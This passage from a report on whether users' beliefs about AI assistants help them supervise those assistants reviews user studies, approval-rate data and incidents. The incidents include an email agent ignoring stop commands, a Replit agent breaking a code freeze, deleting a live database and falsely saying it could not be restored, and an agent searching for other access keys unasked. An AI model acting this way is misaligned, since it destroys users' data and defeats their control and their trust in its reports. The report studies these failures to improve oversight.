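The explanation didn't make people significantly more satisfied with their playlists. Participants whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, and they spent less time on it. But the correlation was weak, with improvement in understanding accounting for only 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. It may also have arisen because people who enjoyed adjusting their stations learned more by doing so.

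If the explanation did help, it may be because it told people which control to use. Someone who knows how the recommender compares artists can see why a specific term like "Merseybeat" steers it better than a broad one like "oldies", and can then hear whether the change worked. The writing assistant's longer video also explained how to steer suggestions, but steering doesn't remove a spelling mistake.

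The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to. In the music study, 22 of the 30 people who received the explanation became more confident with computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't receive it. Both explanations may therefore have made people more comfortable with the system. Only the writing experiment contained planted mistakes, so the music study couldn't show whether people also became less careful.

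### Supervising an agent that plans and then acts

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent that did everyday tasks in a simulation. The experiment varied what people could do about the agent's mistakes rather than what they believed about it, so it tests whether people intervene when they can, which informed users would also need to do.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5. It wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into one action, such as setting an alarm. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started. Others could approve, correct or replace each action before it ran, much like answering a permission prompt. Some could do both, and some could do neither. Participants earned five pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

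The table shows the results for the 63 people who could only watch. They said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the result.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got it right | Judged the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 48% |
| Check and pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 78% |
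| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 51% |
| Set and change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 89% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 37% |

Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, although the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. He and colleagues think the plans' clear, logical layout made them look more reliable than they were. One participant later wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

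The researchers counted trust as misplaced whenever the plan was flawed. This overstates misplaced trust in the credit card task, where 79% of people trusted the flawed plan but the agent succeeded 78% of the time. The measure also misses misplaced trust in the Japan trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent nearly always went on to choose an unsuitable itinerary. The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because the plan always failed and 89% of people trusted it.

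People judged results better than plans. Participants were right 66% of the time, while someone who trusted every result would have been right 54% of the time on average. Even so, about half the participants trusted the result of the currency task after the agent had made only one of the two trades.

People who recognised a failure couldn't always fix it. The currency plan put both trades in a single step, and the agent could take only one action per step. Among people who could approve actions but not edit the plan, 44% recognised that the result was wrong, but none could correct it because they had no way to add the missing trade. This is the lack of causal power that Sterz and colleagues describe.

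People who could edit the plan only had to split the step in two. The tutorial had explained that each step should contain one action, yet only 10% to 13% of them ended up with a correct result. The tutorial wasn't enough for most people to spot the problem, but how much it helped is unknown because there was no untrained comparison group.

Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan. Users could compare the agent's itinerary with the request and choose a different itinerary. Success rose, but only from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan and from 3% to 22% among those who could.

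Intervening could also make results worse. The agent's plan for the alarm task was already sound, but when people could edit it, success fell from 95% to 75% with automatic execution and from 89% to 82% when they also approved each action. Across all six tasks, neither editing plans nor approving actions significantly improved the results, and both made the work more demanding and people less confident.

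Of the 124 participants who could approve actions, 114 changed at least one, and 104 of the 121 who could edit plans did so. But they often failed to make the change that was needed. Participants who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging the results (a correlation of −0.20).

The agent's success rates are out of date. The tasks that people considered risky were also the ones with flawed plans, so the study can't show whether risk makes people more careful. Its finding about plausible plans may hold for longer, because better models write more convincing ones. He and colleagues propose, but did not test, showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. For the currency task, this preview would show one trade where the user had asked for two.

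### Telling people what kind of thing an assistant is

Researchers can also change beliefs by describing the same assistant in different ways. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, they told each person either that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about its users, or that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

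Among participants told that the chatbot cared, 88% believed what they were told, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and 44% of those told that it was malicious. Participants told that it cared rated its advice as more effective and wrote to it more warmly. Their warmth drew warmer replies, which seemed to confirm what they had been told. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

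The 56% who rejected the warning were right that the chatbot wasn't malicious, so the result doesn't show that people ignore warnings. The experiment does show that a sentence or two can change people's opinion of a chatbot and how they talk to it. MIT News doesn't report whether the descriptions affected how well people recognised bad advice, which a test of oversight would need to measure.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, came closer to measuring oversight. They made three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how models generate text, the tool video described the tasks they suit, and the companion video treated them as social partners with intentions. The researchers then asked 470 people, some of whom had watched no video, how much they thought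 language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

People who saw the companion video credited models with more of these capacities than the other groups did. The same happened in a second study of 604 people nine months later, in which participants also used a model's answers to look up facts. There, the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

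Unlike the writing experiment, this result suggests that learning how an assistant works can sometimes make people more careful. The kind of flaw may explain the difference. Readers can see a contradiction in the answer itself, and those who have just learned how a model generates text may be more likely to treat it as a warning sign. The machine video may help people less when an answer is false but consistent. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people notice inconsistency in a model's answers more readily than incorrectness.

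An answer can contradict itself and still reach the right conclusion, so users who rely less on inconsistent answers aren't necessarily catching mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe the videos' effects on reliance as nuanced, so the result is a better reason to run further tests than to show every new user a video about how models work.

### Showing more, or adapting to what people expect

A product can also try to correct people's beliefs while they use it. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, gave 16 regular chatbot users four versions of a search assistant. The simplest showed only the answer. The next added links to sources, the third also showed the assistant's search query, and the last added a line stating whether the answer appeared in the sources.

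People liked the links and used them to check answers. One participant, who was trying to identify a mushroom, found that a link had nothing to do with mushrooms and decided to look at all the other sources. But most people didn't infer from the links that the assistant had searched the web. Some had seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing an answer. The few who did infer it already understood such assistants better than most.

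Average satisfaction fell from 5.0 out of 7 with the plainest version to 3.4 with the third, then rose to 4.3 with the last. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the extra information made people more aware of the assistant's limits. But everyone used the versions in the same order, so people may instead have become tired or more critical over time. The researchers didn't count how many false answers people caught.

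In a 2023 study by Spatharioti and colleagues, people using a search tool based on a language model had trouble noticing false information. Highlighting the parts of an answer in which the model had high or low confidence reduced their overreliance. The highlighting showed users which words most needed checking, so they didn't have to understand the model.

Another approach is to make the assistant behave as people expect instead of changing their beliefs. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024) tested this with 63 people who asked a chatbot about the rules for business-travel expenses. One version answered every question immediately, another led everyone through a fixed series of questions, and an adaptive version chose between the two based on how the user phrased the request.

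| Version | Successful conversations | Success when the answer depended on the user's trip | User's rating of the answer (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 77% | 58% | 2.9 |
| Immediate answer | 57% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Fixed questions | 44% | 23% | 2.4 |

Participants began with different expectations about how to use a chatbot. For example, some expected it to understand only keywords, while others expected to write naturally. Those who expected a longer conversation or a personal answer were less successful with the version that answered immediately. After three conversations with this version, people were much less likely to believe that a chatbot would help them clarify a vague question. They could correct this belief quickly because they could easily see that the chatbot didn't ask them anything.

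The success rate was 33 percentage points higher with the adaptive version than with the fixed questions, but users' ratings of the answers differed by only half a point. Vanderlyn and colleagues note that most participants knew little about business travel and may have struggled to tell whether an answer was correct. Adapting to people's expectations can therefore give them more correct answers without helping them recognise incorrect ones.

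### Which kinds of knowledge have improved oversight

The evidence most directly supports telling users where a particular answer is likely to be wrong. Highlighting doubtful passages reduced overreliance, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence. Such warnings depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty. They would not have helped the 89% who trusted the currency plan unless the agent had detected the problem.

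Knowing how to correct a system seems to help when people can quickly see the effect. The evidence comes from a music recommender and from Kieras and Bovair's starship panel, where a flashing light confirmed success. Agents often give no such signal. A user who edits a plan may not learn whether the edit helped until the agent has finished, and may never learn.

Explaining to people how language models generally work has had mixed results. It made them warier of contradictory answers in one experiment, but may have led them to accept more spelling mistakes in another. Such explanations may help mainly with the mistakes they lead people to expect. Knowing that an assistant makes mistakes is also not enough to stop people from accepting them, since everyone in the writing experiment knew this and many still accepted flawed suggestions.

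None of these experiments changed what people believed about an agent's access, memory or autonomy, where a false belief could do the most damage. A researcher could change the .gitignore belief by telling half of a group of programmers that their coding agent can read Git-ignored files, and telling the other half something unrelated of the same length. Everyone would then supervise the agent while it opened a file of fake secrets, and the researcher would count how many people stopped it or removed the secrets beforehand. If 40% of the uninformed group and 55% of the informed group did so, the study would need about 170 people per group, seven times as many as the writing experiment had per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

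## What usage records and incidents show

Coding agents log what their users approve, reject and interrupt. The logs cover real work, where a missed mistake can harm the user, and far more people than an experiment could include. But they contain no direct evidence of what users believed. Incident reports sometimes contain such evidence, because people who lose data often explain what they had expected the agent to do.

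### How often users approve, interrupt and let agents run

Claude Code users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or switch on automatic approval for all of them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

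Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Users who approve every action can reject a bad one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt to correct it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, or they may have differed from other users from the start. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have left long before reaching that number.

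Users seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the work right. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists.

Interruptions are also a small part of how users correct an agent. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time, but they sent a correction after it had finished for about 46% of prompts. They sent these corrections about as often in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. Yet code from those agent-written sessions introduced about four times as many security vulnerabilities per thousand lines as code that people wrote alone, so many of the corrections were probably about something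 other than security. Correcting an agent afterwards also works better for code than for an email it has already sent.

Usage records may also contain signs that users underestimate their assistants. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It may be right, but many tasks take 45 seconds because they are small, and Anthropic benefits when people hand over more work. To show underestimation, a researcher would need to find tasks that users had kept for themselves and test whether the agent could do them.

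### Three explanations for one approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic sees such a high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

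We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether users are well informed, approving out of habit, or mistaken about what they are approving. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful, and three users each reject 30, all three have an approval rate of 97%, whether or not they rejected the harmful requests.

| User | How they choose what to reject | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
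| Informed | Works out what each command would do | 0 |
| Habitual | Clicks "no" now and then without reading | About 29 |
| Mistaken | Rejects commands that look complicated, although the harmful ones look simple | 30 |

All three have an approval rate of 97%. If only one of the 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfectly informed user would approve 99.9% of them, and a user who approved 97% would be too cautious.

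Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. This suggests that they still read at least some of what it shows them, though rejecting a plan may only mean that they would prefer a different approach. Users may also find it easier to judge a plan for their own project than a terminal command.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

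Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A developer may know that agents can leak passwords and still not see that the command on the screen could leak theirs. The developers reported their own habits, and some may have skipped close review because the agent was working in an isolated environment. The researchers also discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, many because people had finished suspiciously fast.

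### Planting a dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a model that evaluates each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

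The result rules out informed, attentive approval for most of the testers, at least in that setting. It is less clear how much of the approval came from habit and how much from misunderstanding. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their understanding of terminal commands is unlikely to get worse within an hour or two, so the decline in refusals looks like fatigue, unless the testers who saw the most prompts also clicked fastest.

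But fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% approved the command near the start. They may have brought the habit with them, or not understood the command. They may also have assumed that nothing was at stake, because they were working in a test environment on somebody else's project. The vendor had in fact made sure that no dangerous command could run. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also published the figure to justify a change to its product, so it would be valuable for outside researchers to repeat the study on participants' own projects.

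A question asked at the moment of approval could separate the three explanations. Just after the user clicks "approve", and before the command runs, the software would hide the command and ask, "What could that command change?" Suppose the command was *python cleanup.py*, which runs a program in the project folder. The options might be:

- Only files in the project folder
- Any file that my account can change
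- Nothing, because it only reads files
- I don't know
- I didn't read it

The second answer is correct unless the agent is in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what commands can reach. People who choose it probably understand the request. Those who choose the first or third have a false belief about access. Those who choose the last either approve out of habit or have a reason they can give when asked a follow-up question, such as knowing that the agent is in a sandbox. Researchers should ask each person only once or twice, because the question would make people read the next prompt more carefully.

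It would also be useful to ask users about their settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let certain terminal commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules cover every Python program, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing any command. Someone might write such a rule to avoid approving the same test 20 times. The setting alone doesn't show whether they accepted the risk or didn't realise that the rule also covers a program the agent wrote a minute ago to delete files.

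### When software does the approving

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In this mode, the automated check from the experiment replaces most permission prompts. Cursor has made a similar system the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in Cursor's version interrupt the user at least once. Approval rates will reveal less about users in future because users make fewer of the decisions.

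The change also altered which answers are correct on a test of users' understanding. The statement "Claude Code asks me before it changes a file in the project folder" was true under the default rules that Zhong and colleagues compared. In auto mode, the agent edits those files without asking, so the statement is now false for many users. Someone who learned the old rule and hasn't noticed the change underestimates the agent's autonomy.

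Auto mode may well be safer than manual approval by a tired user. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But auto mode was optional then, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't. Flagged sessions also aren't typical of sessions in general.

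Users of auto mode still need accurate beliefs about when the software will ask for confirmation. In an early test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the automated check let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as permitted by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A user who expects a confirmation prompt before any destructive action may phrase requests more loosely than is safe.

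### Drivers of partly automated cars

Carmakers have relied on people to supervise automation for longer than the makers of AI agents have. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three such systems. Its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

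With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of up to about seven points, so chance can't explain the gap between Nissan's drivers and the others. The systems' design may explain part of it, but *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, the journal article on the survey, cautions that the owners differ too. The question also has the same weakness as an approval rate. A driver may feel comfortable because they believe the car can drive itself, or because they know it can't but have so far looked at their phone without consequences.

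A later IIHS survey came closer to testing understanding. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes how researchers showed owners a video of a driver steering a little within the lane, to gauge whether they understood how their own system would respond. As with coding agents, the correct answer depends on the brand, because some systems stay on when the driver does this and others stop keeping the car centred.

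Drivers who have already experienced a fault can still be harmed by it. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into a highway barrier, killing the driver. ABC7 News reported, citing investigators' documents, that the car had steered towards the same spot several times before and that the driver had taken control each time to stay in his lane. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that he failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed the system's limitations and the car's poor monitoring of the driver's attention.

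The driver had good reason to know that Autopilot failed at that spot, but he was apparently not looking on the day of the crash. Overreliance is hard to separate from other causes. In March 2026, the NTSB found that overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. For one of them, in Philadelphia, it also cited the driver's alcohol impairment and his or her distraction, probably by a phone.

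The comparison with software assistants fails in several ways, one of which is that a car can check whether its driver is paying attention. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes a test in which the driver looked away with both hands off the wheel. Lexus's system began sounding and flashing alerts after four seconds and started an emergency slowdown after 16. A software assistant's permission prompt requires only a click, so a user can respond without reading it.

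A driver who looks ahead can also see a stationary car, whereas a user can read an invented reference closely and not notice that it is fake. But software users can often undo a mistake. Claude judged only 0.8% of nearly a million actions sampled from Anthropic's programming interface to be irreversible. A user who leaves an agent to work alone for an hour may also be using it as its maker intended, while a driver who stops watching the road is misusing the car.

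### Memory: an instruction lost from a long session

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directed AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. In posts that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that this had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the session, and the condensed version left out her instruction.

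The agent began running commands to clear out old email. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, Yue told it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". It continued, and she reportedly had to shut it down on the computer where it was running, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

Yue made this mistake despite her expertise in AI and despite testing the agent first, as a careful user should. The practice inbox was too small to trigger the condensing, so the test couldn't reveal the problem. A copy of the full inbox would have made a better test. It is unclear from her posts whether she had a false belief about the agent's memory or knew about condensing but didn't expect it to happen.

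Yue noticed the mistake within minutes, so by then she needed a more reliable way to stop the agent than a chat message. Giving the agent read-only access beforehand would have protected the emails even after it lost the instruction.

### Autonomy: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

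Lemkin seems to have expected the freeze to hold, but it was only an instruction, and nothing in the software prevented the agent from breaking it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later conclusion that "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps. He added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

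The incident also involved the agent's access, because it could change live data while still developing the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and said the company had begun automatically separating the development and live databases. It was also working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing the code. With both in place, a user with the same mistaken belief about a freeze could still keep their data.

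Most of what is known comes from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack points out that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check how clearly he had told the agent to stop. It also questions whether a quickly built trial project should be called a production system.

### Failure modes: asking an assistant about itself

After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, and at first he believed it. But according to Replit's introductory documentation, users could roll an app back to an earlier checkpoint, which would also undo changes to the database, and the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

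A language model may answer a question about an assistant's abilities without having the product's current documentation or checking whether a rollback is possible. It may also have been trained before the feature existed. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) adds that the same question can get different answers each time because models generate text with some randomness.

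An agent's explanation of its own behaviour deserves the same caution. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and several news reports repeated this. It wrote this after Lemkin had questioned it about a disaster, when a confession was a likely response, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. Researchers studying incidents should rely on logs of the agent's commands where they can get them.

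Users who want to know what an assistant can do have better sources, such as the settings or the documentation, which can be wrong but at least describes the product. For something as important as a rollback, the safest check is to delete a copy of the data and try to restore it before the real data are at risk.

### Access: credentials the user didn't supply

The best evidence of a false belief about what an assistant can access is still the surprise of the Cursor user who found that the agent had opened .env. The secrets in that file are not known to have been stolen.

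Agents can also look for additional access. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal log of incidents, an agent failed to log in to a service partway through a task. Without asking, it began searching the computer's configuration files and settings for other access keys. A user who thinks an agent can use only the keys they gave it would not expect this, but the agent may be able to use any key it can find. Anthropic's account omits what the user believed and whether the search did any harm, so it is evidence only about what agents do.

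### How common the beliefs are, and whether knowledge would have helped

The number of incidents a false belief causes shows little about how many people hold it. Suppose 400,000 users hold one false belief and 20,000 hold another. If the first leads to a public incident for one holder in 40,000 and the second for one in 2,000, each produces ten incidents, although the first is 20 times as common. News coverage distorts the numbers further, because an AI safety expert who loses control of her inbox is more likely to be reported on than a florist who does. Users who underestimate their assistant hardly ever appear in incident records, because people rarely report wasted time as an incident.

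Incidents also can't show what would have happened if the user had known more. People describe their earlier beliefs after learning what went wrong, and there is no matching user who had better information and faced the same agent. Lemkin told Fortune that even if he had known better, "the same things would have happened", because the agent would still have deleted the database. But he thought he would have challenged the agent's claim about the damage and found out sooner that it was wrong.
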